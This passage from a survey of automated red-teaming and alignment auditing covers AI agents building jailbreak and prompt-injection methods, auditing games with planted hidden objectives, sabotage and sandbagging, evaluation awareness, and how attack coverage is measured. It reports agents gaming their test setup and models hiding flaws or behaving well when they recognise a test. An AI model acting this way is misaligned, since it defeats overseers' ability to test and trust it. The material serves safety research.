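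An attacker model's refusals can also make a safety test misleading. If the attacker refuses in 97 of 100 sessions and fails in the other three, the target has faced only three attacks, but a careless report would describe 100 failed ones. Testers need to count attacker refusals separately, just as they need to separate a target's refusals from a judge's mistakes.

### Building on known methods

*Claudini* (2026) describes a useful test of how much capable models depend on human ideas. Its agents wrote programs for gradient-guided suffix search rather than writing attacks directly. Each agent started with a library of 33 published methods. It read the existing methods and their results, proposed a new one, wrote the code, tested it with a fixed amount of compute, and used the result to plan the next version.

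The agents improved on all of them. In one test, the target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. Claude Opus 4.6 developed its methods on a single harmful request, and the researchers then tried them on 40 new ones. The best methods from two separate runs succeeded on 75% and 80% of the new requests, compared with 48% for the best published method.

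In another test, the agents developed methods for forcing models to produce random strings. The researchers then used those methods for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist it. The best methods succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best existing method after automatic tuning. The agents had never worked on that model or on prompt injection, so their methods were not specific to that target.

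Most of this progress came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. One of Opus's most successful versions combined two of its earlier ones. Opus then made 46 variants that differed only in their settings. New ideas were rare and were mostly ways to get a stuck search moving again. *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new kind of algorithm.

Both agents did much better with the full library than with only the standard method, known as GCG. The researchers measured progress with a loss, a number that falls as the target becomes more likely to produce the chosen string. Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 with the library and 2.12 with only GCG, while GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 and 6.03. The best published method scored 1.70 after automatic tuning, so each agent beat it only with the library. The agents given only GCG still had internet access. Opus used it to find one of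 the missing methods, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings.

How well the agents used the library depended on the model:

| Method | Loss on new random strings (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Best from Kimi K2.6 | 0.24 |
| Best from Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 |
| Best from GPT-5.5, excluding a shortcut | 2.10 |
| Best published method, after tuning | 2.45 |
| Best from GLM-5.1 | 3.64 |
| Best published method, before tuning | 4.02 |

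Kimi and Opus independently produced the same basic idea. That may mean the idea is good, but it also raises a concern about coverage, because running two different attacker models does not guarantee two different sets of attacks.

Some of the agents' cleverest reasoning was about the test rather than the target model. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found that the input space was longer than the string it had to make the model output, so it started the search with that string already in the input. This gave the lowest loss of any method on new strings (0.04), but did worse than the tuned published method against Meta-SecAlign-70B. In one run, after about 95 versions of its method, Opus began exceeding the length limit, searching for lucky random starting points and reusing its previous best answer. Its score improved greatly on the request it had practised on, but its attacks worked no better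 on new requests.

*Claudini* suggests that the agents' lack of new ideas may come from the set-up rather than the models. The agents had to run a complete attack to test each idea, while a human researcher can try part of an idea, look at what went wrong and build intuition. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train bad behaviour, such as deception, out of a model. The best agent methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not help, which seems to conflict with the previous study, but the agents searched the published literature before they proposed anything, so they already had plenty of human ideas to draw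 on. Together, the two studies suggest that capable agents need a field's accumulated methods more than a few hours of an expert's advice.

### Reasoning or well-guided search?

GPT-Red, Anvil and the *Claudini* agents all do a lot of searching. In an interview quoted by SiliconANGLE, Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, called it "very, very good at finding exactly what will work", which is praise for a thorough search. In the cyber tests, more than 84% of Anvil's sessions included at least five attempts in a row to find the edge of what the classifier would allow. The *Claudini* agents used most of their versions to adjust settings.

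They also do things that brute-force methods don't. Anvil can divide a large task into smaller ones, work out an order for them, and search for an acceptable version of each. When Anthropic replayed a fixed set of old attacks against its improved leak classifier, only 0.4% got past it, down from 31.5%. Anvil could still get substantial leaks from models with the improved safeguards by adapting its attacks instead of just replaying known ones, though it needed thousands of requests.

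These systems probably both reason and search, with reasoning setting the direction and search making up most of the steps that follow. How much each contributes is unclear. GPT-Red's new attack class, for example, could have come from an insight into how models treat their own reasoning. The same attack could also have come from a huge number of trials in which training rewarded an accidental success.

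Testers could rule out blind repetition by measuring how an attacker's chance of success per attempt changes over a run. If the attempts are independent, the chance is the same after 1,000 failures as at the start. If the attacker is learning, the chance should rise. Testers would have to run the attacker many times from scratch on the same goal, because a mixture of easy and hard goals makes the chance appear to fall as the easy ones drop out. A rising chance would show that the attacker learns from feedback, but not that it reasons like an expert, because a program that keeps whichever wording scores best could produce the same rise.

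A more revealing test would require the attacker to write down why the target fails, as Mao and colleagues' system does, and then predict which of 50 unfamiliar requests will get through. An attacker that understands the weakness should be able to do this before sending any of them. If a simple statistical model with access to the same past results predicts just as well, the attacker's explanation has added nothing to its predictions.

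Testers could also tamper with the feedback by giving the attacker the true outcome and score of each attempt but showing it the target's response to a different attempt. An attacker that draws conclusions from the target's explanations would then do much worse, while one that mainly follows the scores would lose little.

Anthropic could test whether Anvil can do the expert's reasoning by running it once with no starting strategies and once with descriptions of the 18 strategies that only people used. If Anvil does well with the descriptions but never finds those strategies without them, it can carry out an expert's ideas but still needs the expert to supply some of them.

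## Can capable models find failures nobody specified?

Capable models can find some failures that nobody specified. AI agents have found flaws that researchers planted in test models, and automated searches have found strange behaviour in commercial models that nobody planted. But the agents miss many planted flaws, and people usually supply a rule or a scenario, or at least tell the agents that there is something to find.

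### Searching without a forbidden request

GPT-Red and Anvil always tried to make the target do something specified in advance. Suppose a shop's chatbot follows its refund rules, and the owner asks a tester whether anything else is wrong. The tester sees it recommend the most expensive kettle to a customer who mentioned a new baby. The reply breaks no rule, and that kettle may be the best choice. To learn more, the tester has to guess that the baby affected the recommendation, then compare what the chatbot recommends to dozens of customers who mention a baby and dozens who don't. If it does steer new parents towards more expensive products, someone still has to decide whether that is a fault.

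A tester attempting a jailbreak can skip most of this, because a judge can score every attempt against a known goal. A tester looking for unspecified failures has no such score to improve, and false alarms accumulate. If a statistical test wrongly flags 5% of harmless patterns, checking 200 of them will produce about ten false alarms.

It is also hard to know what the tester missed, since nobody has a list of the chatbot's real faults. Auditing games avoid this problem. One group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. The organisers know what the flaw is, so they can check whether the second group found it.

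### A model with a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, which score replies during training, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, if reward models overrated replies that end with a compliment, the model would add compliments whether or not users wanted them.

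*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. If every team had the same chance of succeeding, a 95% interval for that chance would run from about 19% to 99%.

A fresh copy of an AI agent can replay the game, unlike a person who already knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an investigator agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal workings. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs, and one of its main weaknesses was fixating on its first ideas. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another layer of the system combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

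This gain is smaller than it may look. If each run independently had a 13% chance of success, at least one of four runs would find the correct answer 43% of the time (1 − 0.87^4), and at least one of ten would find it 75% of the time. Pooling many runs should therefore have done better than 42%, unless the agents tended to make the same mistakes or the system failed to pick out the correct answer. Anthropic also used the same game to develop the agent, so the result may overstate its ability.

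The agent depended heavily on privileged access. Anthropic found that searching the training data and inspecting the model's internals were key to winning, and outside testers often cannot do either.

Another of the company's agents held hundreds of parallel conversations with each target and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. But it produced many possibly worrying transcripts, and a person had to read them to decide which mattered.

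### AuditBench and the problem of forming a hypothesis

AuditBench extends the game to 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues took 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and planted each one in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The versions combined two methods of teaching the behaviour with two methods of training the model not to confess it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour.

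| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that has the target continue many varied texts | 58.0% |
| A helper model that has the target write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that forces many different openings on the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool | 30.9% |
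| A version of the target adjusted internally towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all increase the number of prompts tested. In each, the helper model writes a varied batch of prompts, runs the target on all of them and gives the agent the results. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often left them unused. It never used text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

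One planted behaviour shows how a batch of prompts can suggest a hypothesis. The target model praised anything Anthropic researchers showed it and treated everyone else normally. With chat alone, the agent rarely discovered this, because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When the target had to write users' messages, it invented users who worked there. The agent tried that identity, compared it with others, and found the favouritism in up to 15 of 16 runs.

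The averages hide large differences between models. When researchers had planted the behaviour by training models on documents describing it, text continuation with a helper succeeded more than 80% of the time. The hardest group had learned the behaviour from example conversations and was then explicitly penalised for confessing to it. For that group, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

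Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often failed to reach the right answer even when they had good evidence. Thinking of the right hypothesis was harder for them than checking one. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A tool that inspects the model's internals pointed to programming problems and their input formats, but the agents asked general questions about coding and never tested for cheating. In another case, the summaries plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agents reported flattery.

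Another approach is to train the target to report its own flaws. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model and trained a small add-on that made the copies describe them. They then attached the add-on to models with unfamiliar flaws. On AuditBench, an agent using the add-on succeeded 59% of the time, about the same as with the best tool in the table. The add-on produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models (89%), so the agent again failed to make full use of the evidence.

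Shenoy and colleagues also tried the add-on with a copy of the hidden-objective model. With it, the model identified 16 of its 52 planted habits, compared with two without it, but never the objective that linked them. This omission is serious because a developer who corrects those 16 habits without knowing their common cause will leave the other 36 in place.

A person can make up for some of these weaknesses. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), one researcher examined five models, three of which Anthropic had trained to sabotage its work without hiding it. An agent had already produced about 2,100 conversations with the models. The researcher correctly classified all five within two hours, while the agent's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual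 conversations, but those warnings got lost when it summarised thousands of conversations. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

### Searching for kinds of question

Abstractive red teaming looks for ordinary questions that make a model break a stated principle, such as a ban on sexism. It searches over categories of question instead of single prompts. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of questions in Chinese about family roles.

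As with the shop chatbot's weakness in Welsh, a few questions from the right category can expose a failure that a huge random sample would miss, but that category is hard to find.

Rahn and colleagues started with 1.4 million questions from public datasets and had Claude describe the features of each, such as its topic, tone and format. They used these descriptions to train two small models, one to generate realistic categories and the other to write realistic questions within them. For each of 12 principles, a reward model scores how badly a reply breaks it. A category's score R(c) is the average over 16 questions and replies:

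R(c) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₆) / 16

One of their two search methods, query-category iteration, works like this:

1. The program generates random categories, sends the target a question from each, and keeps the five questions whose replies score worst for behaviour.
2. A strong language model lists the features that the five questions share. This list becomes the new category.
3. The program tries different subsets of those features, along with some new random categories. With four features and 240 questions, it writes 48 questions for subsets of each size from one to four, and 48 for random categories.
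4. It keeps the five worst-scoring questions from the old and new sets and returns to step 2.

Each search quickly settles on one kind of question, so the program runs 15 searches in parallel. Each round uses 3,600 questions, so the total budget of 102,400 allows about 28 rounds.

The other method trains the category generator with reinforcement learning to produce higher-scoring categories. It leaves the model that writes the questions unchanged, so the questions stay realistic.

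Both methods found much worse behaviour than random sampling did with the same number of questions. These are the scores of the highest-scoring categories found for GPT-4.1-mini. Higher scores mean worse behaviour, and scores are comparable only within a row.

| Principle | Random categories | Reinforcement learning | Query-category iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
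| No support for illegal activity | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| No religious discrimination | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

Without further restrictions, the searches often rediscovered questions that looked like jailbreak attempts, so the team added a filter that rejected questions openly asking for bad behaviour. With the filter in place, the team found that Llama 3.1 8B often predicted that AI would rule humanity when asked in Chinese for a long-range timeline of technology. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote fondly of its childhood in China when asked for an essay about the Spring Festival.

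Rahn and colleagues place their method between fixed tests, which contain too few questions to catch rare failures, and prompt optimisation, which finds prompts that real users are unlikely to type. The method also falls between brute force and reasoning. Like a brute-force search, the program sends tens of thousands of questions and keeps whatever scores well. But it produces a plain-language claim about where the model fails, which anyone can test on new questions. It also removes features to see whether the failure remains, much as an expert would in a controlled comparison.

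The category doesn't explain the failure, though. A developer who knows that Chinese timelines lead to predictions of AI rule still doesn't know whether the cause is the language, science fiction in the training data or something else. People still wrote the 12 principles, and the method can't find failures that need a long conversation, because the team trained its question writer only on the first message of each chat.

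### What people still supply to Petri

Petri, the tool that supplied some of the conversation summaries in AuditBench, relies more on people for the hypothesis. A researcher writes a short scenario, called a seed, which might put the target in charge of a company's email and have it come across evidence of fraud. An auditor model then plays the users and invents file contents and tool results. It can also go back and try a different approach. Another model scores the conversation for traits such as deception and flattery. Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seeds when it released Petri in October 2025.

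People therefore decide what might go wrong, in which situations, and which traits to score, while the auditor works out the details. Those details can still expose unexpected behaviour. In the tests about workplace wrongdoing, some models tried to report their employer even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. When working on seeds, the team spent most of its time brainstorming possible behaviours and scenarios, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues.

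AuditBench shows how much the choice of seeds matters. Many of Petri's default seeds involve chances to commit sabotage, but few of the planted behaviours were related to sabotage. In 41 of 64 runs with Petri's summaries, the agent identified a model that gave in to mistaken users, up from 17 with chat alone. But for a model that withheld information to protect animals, the number of successful runs fell from 60 to 37. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri.

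### Are planted flaws easier to find?

Success at finding planted flaws in auditing games may not carry over to real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planting a behaviour through narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model. A flaw that emerges gradually from ordinary training may be more diffuse. The agent in these games also knows that each model has a flaw, while an auditor of a real model does not and has to decide when to stop looking.

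Planting flaws deliberately can also make them harder to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), human testers tried to identify models that hide their abilities. They classified only two of five models correctly, even in the more permissive second round. According to the paper, accidental flaws may be easier to detect than ones trained to fool testers.

Automated searches have found real failures in commercial models. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built SURF, a simplified relative of abstractive red teaming. People describe a type of inappropriate behaviour, such as wrongly contradicting the user. SURF then combines features of questions, scores the replies from 0 to 100, and favours features that appear in the worst cases, weighting each feature by the sum of the scores of the stored cases that contain it.

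When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. SURF returned 75 cases for each model and behaviour. For unwarranted contradiction, 52% of the cases were genuine for Haiku 4.5, 23% for GPT-5.1 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. These are shares of the worst cases the search could find, so they don't show how often users would encounter the problem.

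Most of the failures persisted when the prompts were reworded. Murray and colleagues rewrote the top prompts 20 times each and sampled 100 replies to every version. The models typically still failed tens of percent of the time, only slightly less often than with the original wording. The team also traced several failures in Tülu 3, a model with public training data, to accidental patterns in that data. Developers then know the cause of a failure as well as its category.

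Anthropic's agents have also found behaviour that nobody planted. The agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel helped to uncover what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state in Claude 4. Such discoveries show that the methods work on real models, but not what share of real failures the methods find, because nobody has a full list of those failures. Planted flaws remain the most direct way to measure what an auditor misses.

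### When the target recognises the test

A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models chances to sabotage AI safety research and found no sabotage. When the models could reason before answering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

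Suppose a model would sabotage 1% of real tasks but never does so when it recognises a test. If it never recognised a test, 300 tests would have a 95% chance of catching it. If it recognised 36.3% of them at random, the chance would fall to about 85%, and running more tests would make up the difference. But if it recognises every scenario that offers a chance of sabotage, no number of tests will catch it, and the result will look the same as good behaviour, as it does when a judge can't recognise a failure.

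A model's remarks don't reliably show whether it is behaving differently because it thinks it is being tested. It can recognise a test without saying so, or say that it may be in a test and behave as it would anyway. Evaluators still take such remarks seriously. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

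The main remedy is to make tests more realistic. Souly and colleagues modelled their simulation on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and asked models to tell simulated sessions from real ones. On ordinary tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests than real work did. Some of the clues come from the task itself, since models may rarely get such tempting opportunities for sabotage in real use.

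Anthropic rewrote Petri's seeds with more concrete detail and added a classifier that made the auditor redo implausible messages. These changes cut the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested by a median of 47.3%. For most models, misbehaviour stayed about the same rather than increasing, which offers some reassurance that they had not been behaving well only because they recognised the tests.

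That evidence is limited because the changes also made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious. Some models missed them, which could have hidden an increase in misbehaviour. Anthropic also measured recognition only when the models put it into words.

Anthropic handed its test tool Petri to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). The version released at the same time has an add-on called Dish, which Anthropic says can run tests with the instructions and surrounding software that a model has in real use. This removes many artificial details, but a model could still become suspicious of an unusually convenient chance to misbehave.

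## How can coverage be measured?

Coverage is what testing has reached divided by everything it could have reached. Since nobody has a full list of a model's failures, testers divide by something they can list, such as types of harm, attack strategies or areas of a map. This choice can determine which of two testers appears to have covered more.

The share of possible inputs tested is not a useful measure of coverage. Damianakis and Psounis point out in *SoK* (2026) that a 50-token attack from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could take about 10^250 forms, so any feasible amount of testing would cover roughly 0% of them.

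### Two testers and one grid

Suppose Ana and Ben both test the shop's chatbot. They agree on three risks and four strategies, which makes 12 pairings, and count a pairing as covered once an attack of that kind has worked.

| | False authority | Role-play | Long conversation | Another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Refund the shop doesn't owe** | Ana, Ben | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| **Leaked customer address** | Ben | Ben | | |
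| **Insult** | Ben | | Ana | Ana |

Ana has covered six of the 12 pairings (50%) and Ben four (33%). Ana has also covered all four strategies, while Ben has covered two. But Ben has covered all three risks, while Ana has found no way to make the chatbot leak an address. Ben's results are therefore more useful if the shop wants to know which harms are possible, and Ana's are more useful if it wants to know which kinds of message the chatbot handles badly.

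An empty cell can mean that nobody tried the pairing, that two attempts failed, or that a thousand did. A grid is therefore much more informative if it also gives the number of attempts in each cell.

### Grids of risk and strategy

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedClaw*, used a larger grid to steer attacks on personal assistants such as OpenClaw, which store instructions, memories and skills in files between tasks. They crossed nine risks, such as stolen credentials, with 12 strategies, giving 108 pairings. They also split each attack into two stages. The "inject" stage tests whether a malicious instruction can get into the agent's files, and the "trigger" stage starts with the instruction already there and tests whether it causes harm later.

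Without guidance, a generator tends to return to a few familiar pairings. The system therefore counts the attacks it has collected in each part of the grid, and a language model summarises recurring patterns. The system then instructs the generator to favour thinly covered areas and avoid those patterns. Within the first 500 successful attacks, the system had covered every risk and every strategy. It had also covered more than 95 of the 108 pairings for trigger attacks (88%) and more than 65 for inject attacks (60%).

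The same attacks cover a much smaller share of a finer grid. The team's published benchmark has 330 cases and covers 100 of the 108 pairings (93%). Dividing each pairing by the two stages and the five kinds of file makes 1,080 cells. Only 300 of the cases involve those files, so they can fill at most 28% of these cells.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used a much coarser measure, with six categories of failure that include data leaks and misuse of tools:

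coverage = (categories with at least one score above the threshold) / 6

One study gave several red-teaming methods the same query budget against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Three human experts found 12 confirmed vulnerabilities in five of the six categories. The researchers' own system found 47 across all six, and a set of standard templates found 18, also across all six. Coverage measured by category can't distinguish the last two results, because a category counts as covered after a single success.

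Counting the categories covered exposed a problem that other measures missed. Without the requirement to cover different categories, the system still found 44 vulnerabilities and its diversity score fell only slightly, from 0.81 to 0.78, but all 44 were in just two categories.

The easiest way to game a grid is to find one easy success per cell and move on. Measures of evenness help to catch this. He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, use the Gini–Simpson index, which is the chance that two findings picked at random belong to different categories:

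D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²)

Here p₁ to p_K are the shares of findings in each of the K categories. If 100 findings are split 97, 1, 1 and 1 across four categories, coverage is 100% but D is only 0.06. If each category has 25 findings, D is 0.75.

ASPIRE, a system that attacks AI agents, measures coverage by counting distinct combinations of a harmful consequence, an injection method and a place to hide the injection, such as a calendar entry. He et al. ran it in three ways. When it only refined its initial ideas, 45.5% of its tests succeeded, but they covered only 24 combinations. When it only explored new ideas, 40.0% succeeded and covered 81 combinations. When it did both, 52.4% succeeded and covered 96. These counts can be used to compare the searches, but not to calculate how much remains uncovered, because ASPIRE invents some of its methods for each target and so has no fixed total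 of combinations.

### Distance between attacks

Semantic diversity measures how much successful attacks differ in meaning, without needing a list of categories. A model called an encoder turns each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The diversity score is the average distance over all pairs of attacks, where distance is one minus the similarity of their embeddings. A low score suggests that a search has produced near-copies, but rewording alone can raise the score.

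Suppose Ben has three successful attacks that all claim, in almost the same words, that the manager has approved a refund. Each pair is 0.1 apart, so his diversity score, the average distance between pairs, is 0.1. He then rewrites one attack as a sea shanty and another as a row in a spreadsheet. The distances are now 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, which raises the score sixfold to 0.6, even though all three attacks still use the same strategy.

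Ana uses three strategies: she poses as the manager, sets up a role-play and invents an earlier promise. All three of her messages are short complaints about the same kettle, so the distances between them are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, which average 0.23. By this measure, her messages are less than half as diverse as Ben's.

Attacker models can learn to raise their diversity scores without finding new strategies. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) describes experiments with four diversity rewards, in which attackers often raised their scores by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text at the start of their prompts.

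### Maps of model behaviour

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) replaced categories with two continuous scales. One runs from direct requests to highly metaphorical or hypothetical ones. The other runs from claiming no authority to claiming the authority of an administrator or expert. A language model places every prompt on both scales. Dividing each scale into 25 parts gives a map of 625 cells.

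The search starts with 100 prompts and makes 15,000 changes to them. Like Rainbow Teaming, it keeps the most effective prompt in each cell. Judge models score each reply from 0 to 1 in ten categories of harm, and a cell counts as failing if the highest score exceeds 0.5.

| | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells filled | 394 (63%) | 227 (36%) | 452 (72%) |
| Failing cells | 370 | 146 | 0 |
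| Failing share of filled cells | 94% | 64% | 0% |
| Average score | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Highest score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A prompt fills a cell here whether or not the attack works, which is why GPT-5-Mini can have the highest coverage with no failures. Both papers call the result coverage, but AutoRedClaw's grid counts only successful attacks, so its figure excludes cells where every attack failed.

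A search that finds no failures is easier to interpret when we know which parts of the map it covered. Random prompting found no failures in GPT-5-Mini, but it filled only 9% of the map. The map search also found none after filling 72%, which is much better evidence of safety, at least for these two scales.

The two kinds of coverage can also rank attacks differently. On GPT-OSS-20B, the refinement method PAIR filled 63% of the map, compared with 36% for the map search. But PAIR found 73 failing cells, compared with 146 for the map search.

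The number of failing cells depends heavily on the threshold. GPT-5-Mini's filled cells averaged 0.47 and none scored above 0.50, so at least about 70% of them scored above 0.40. If the threshold were lowered to 0.40, most of the filled cells in GPT-5-Mini's map, the safest one, would count as failures.

A search can fill neighbouring cells by repeating the same request while claiming slightly more authority, and half of the program's changes shift prompts along one of the two scales. Munshi and colleagues describe Llama's whole map as a single large area of failure, so its 370 failing cells may form one failure region. The paper's comparisons also mistakenly list 173 failing cells for one attack on Llama that, by the paper's own figures, covered only 45 cells.

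### Clusters, and who draws them

Testers can also let the attacks suggest the categories, as Anthropic did when it compared Anvil with human testers. After grouping the attacks into strategies, they calculate:

coverage = (strategies this tester used) / (strategies anyone used)

Clustering can reveal strategies that nobody thought of in advance, whereas STAR assigned its combinations before testing began. But the denominator of the coverage score includes only strategies that someone has already found, so the testers' combined coverage is always 100%. When a new tester finds new strategies, everyone else's coverage falls.

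The score also depends on who draws the clusters. Suppose Ben claimed false authority in three ways, as the manager, a police officer and the chatbot's developer, and each worked for all three risks. Ana posed only as the manager. If the person drawing the grid counts these as three strategies rather than one, the grid has 18 pairings instead of 12. Ben now covers ten (56%) and overtakes Ana, who still covers six (33%), even though neither has sent another message.

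Researchers have categorized attacks in many ways. Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes for prompt injection and related attacks. Some sort attacks by the attacker's goal, some by the route into the system and others by how the attacker generated the text. None of the more than 20 public datasets they surveyed used a standard set of categories.

Their own taxonomy, PIAtlas, sorts injections only by how the attacker builds the text, regardless of what it asks for or where it is hidden. Each of its six classes changes one thing that affects whether a model obeys:

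- the instruction itself;
- its apparent source;
- how legible it is to anyone inspecting it;
- the reason to comply;
- the situation, such as a fictional role;
- the form of the reply.

To see whether clustering would recover the taxonomy's categories, the researchers used an encoder instructed to focus on how each attack was built. The clusters agreed with the taxonomy about halfway between chance and a perfect match, so the same attacks could still get quite different coverage scores from the two. The researchers also treat the claim that six classes cover the whole space as a hypothesis that new attacks could disprove.

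### AutoPI: more techniques, fewer successes

A fixed taxonomy provides the same set of categories for measuring every attacker's coverage. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) used the PIAtlas taxonomy both to generate prompt injections and to score them. Its version of PIAtlas divides the six classes into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques, and coverage at each level is the share of categories with at least one successful injection.

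For each scenario, AutoPI works like this:

1. It tries a fixed injection, usually one supplied with the benchmark.
2. A language model writes one short injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques, suited to the scenario.
3. For each one that fails, a judge diagnoses the problem and the model writes up to three variants that use the same sub-technique.

This allows up to 529 attempts (1 + 132 × 4), but AutoPI stops at its first success. The researchers also tested a version that skips the taxonomy and only rewrites the fixed injection.

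They compared AutoPI with three other attackers on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated agent tasks, using the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. Climbing the Hill uses an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, PIMiner draws on a library of strategies built in advance, and AutoDojo has a language model improve its injections. The success rates below are the shares of scenarios in which the attacks succeeded, with roughly equal compute for each attacker. Technique coverage comes from longer runs, and the last column shows the average number of techniques in 98 successes.

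| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques covered, of 34 | Techniques in 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed injection alone | 10.4% | 5 | 5.0 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 16.5 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 20.4 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2%, without the hardest tasks | 21 | 18.9 |
| AutoPI, full taxonomy | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the fixed injection | 68.2% | 20 | 14.9 |

Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as the full version of AutoPI but covered ten fewer techniques. More than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. The two versions of AutoPI make a cleaner comparison because they use the same models and software. Each version made 529 attempts. The one that rewrote the fixed injection broke 67.0% of scenarios with 20 techniques, while the one that worked through the taxonomy broke 42.9% with 31.

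The other three attackers succeeded with the three techniques that full AutoPI missed, so together the four attackers got all 34 techniques to work against this model.

AutoPI has an advantage because it writes attacks from the same taxonomy used to measure coverage. To limit this advantage, the researchers ignored which sub-technique AutoPI had specified for each attack. Three separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful text without knowing which attacker had produced it, and a label counted if at least two runs agreed. Only 73% of the successful injections from the first pass through the taxonomy showed the sub-technique that AutoPI had specified. Counting every cell a system targets as covered can therefore overstate its coverage.

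When each attacker contributes the same number of successes, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrinks from nine techniques to 2.5. The researchers also compared embeddings, which don't depend on the taxonomy. AutoPI's average distance was slightly higher than PIMiner's with one encoder (0.47 against 0.45), but PIMiner's was higher with another.

Technique coverage is harder to inflate by rewording than semantic diversity, but an attacker can still inflate it by combining several techniques in one attack. On a smaller benchmark, IPI Arena, PIMiner's attacks had an average of 5.2 technique labels each and AutoPI's had 1.6. In samples of eight successful attacks, PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques and AutoPI covered 8.8. Every technique in a successful attack counts as covered, even if only one of them made the attack succeed.

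On Claude Haiku 5.5, the most resistant target, AutoPI covered five of the six classes, Climbing the Hill covered four, and PIMiner covered two. But AutoPI broke only six of 97 scenarios and the other two broke five each, which is too few to settle much.

A defence can also look better by attack success rate but worse by coverage. In the ASPIRE tests on AgentDojo, a defence called PI-Guard cut the success rate from 52.4% to 42.0%, while another, MELON, cut it only to 51.0%. But Damianakis and Psounis note that MELON removed 18.8% of the distinct vulnerabilities, compared with 12.5% for PI-Guard.

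### What narrow coverage does to training

Developers often train models on the attacks that red teaming finds, so a gap in coverage can become a gap in the next model's defences. There is good evidence that training on a narrow range of attacks leaves such gaps, but less evidence that it makes a model more vulnerable to unseen attacks. Damianakis and Psounis did not train a model on AutoPI's attacks, so their argument relies on other people's work.

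In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to resist a mixture of fixed attacks and attacks generated by reinforcement learning. The generated attacks had concentrated on two templates. After training, attacks from one unseen family succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

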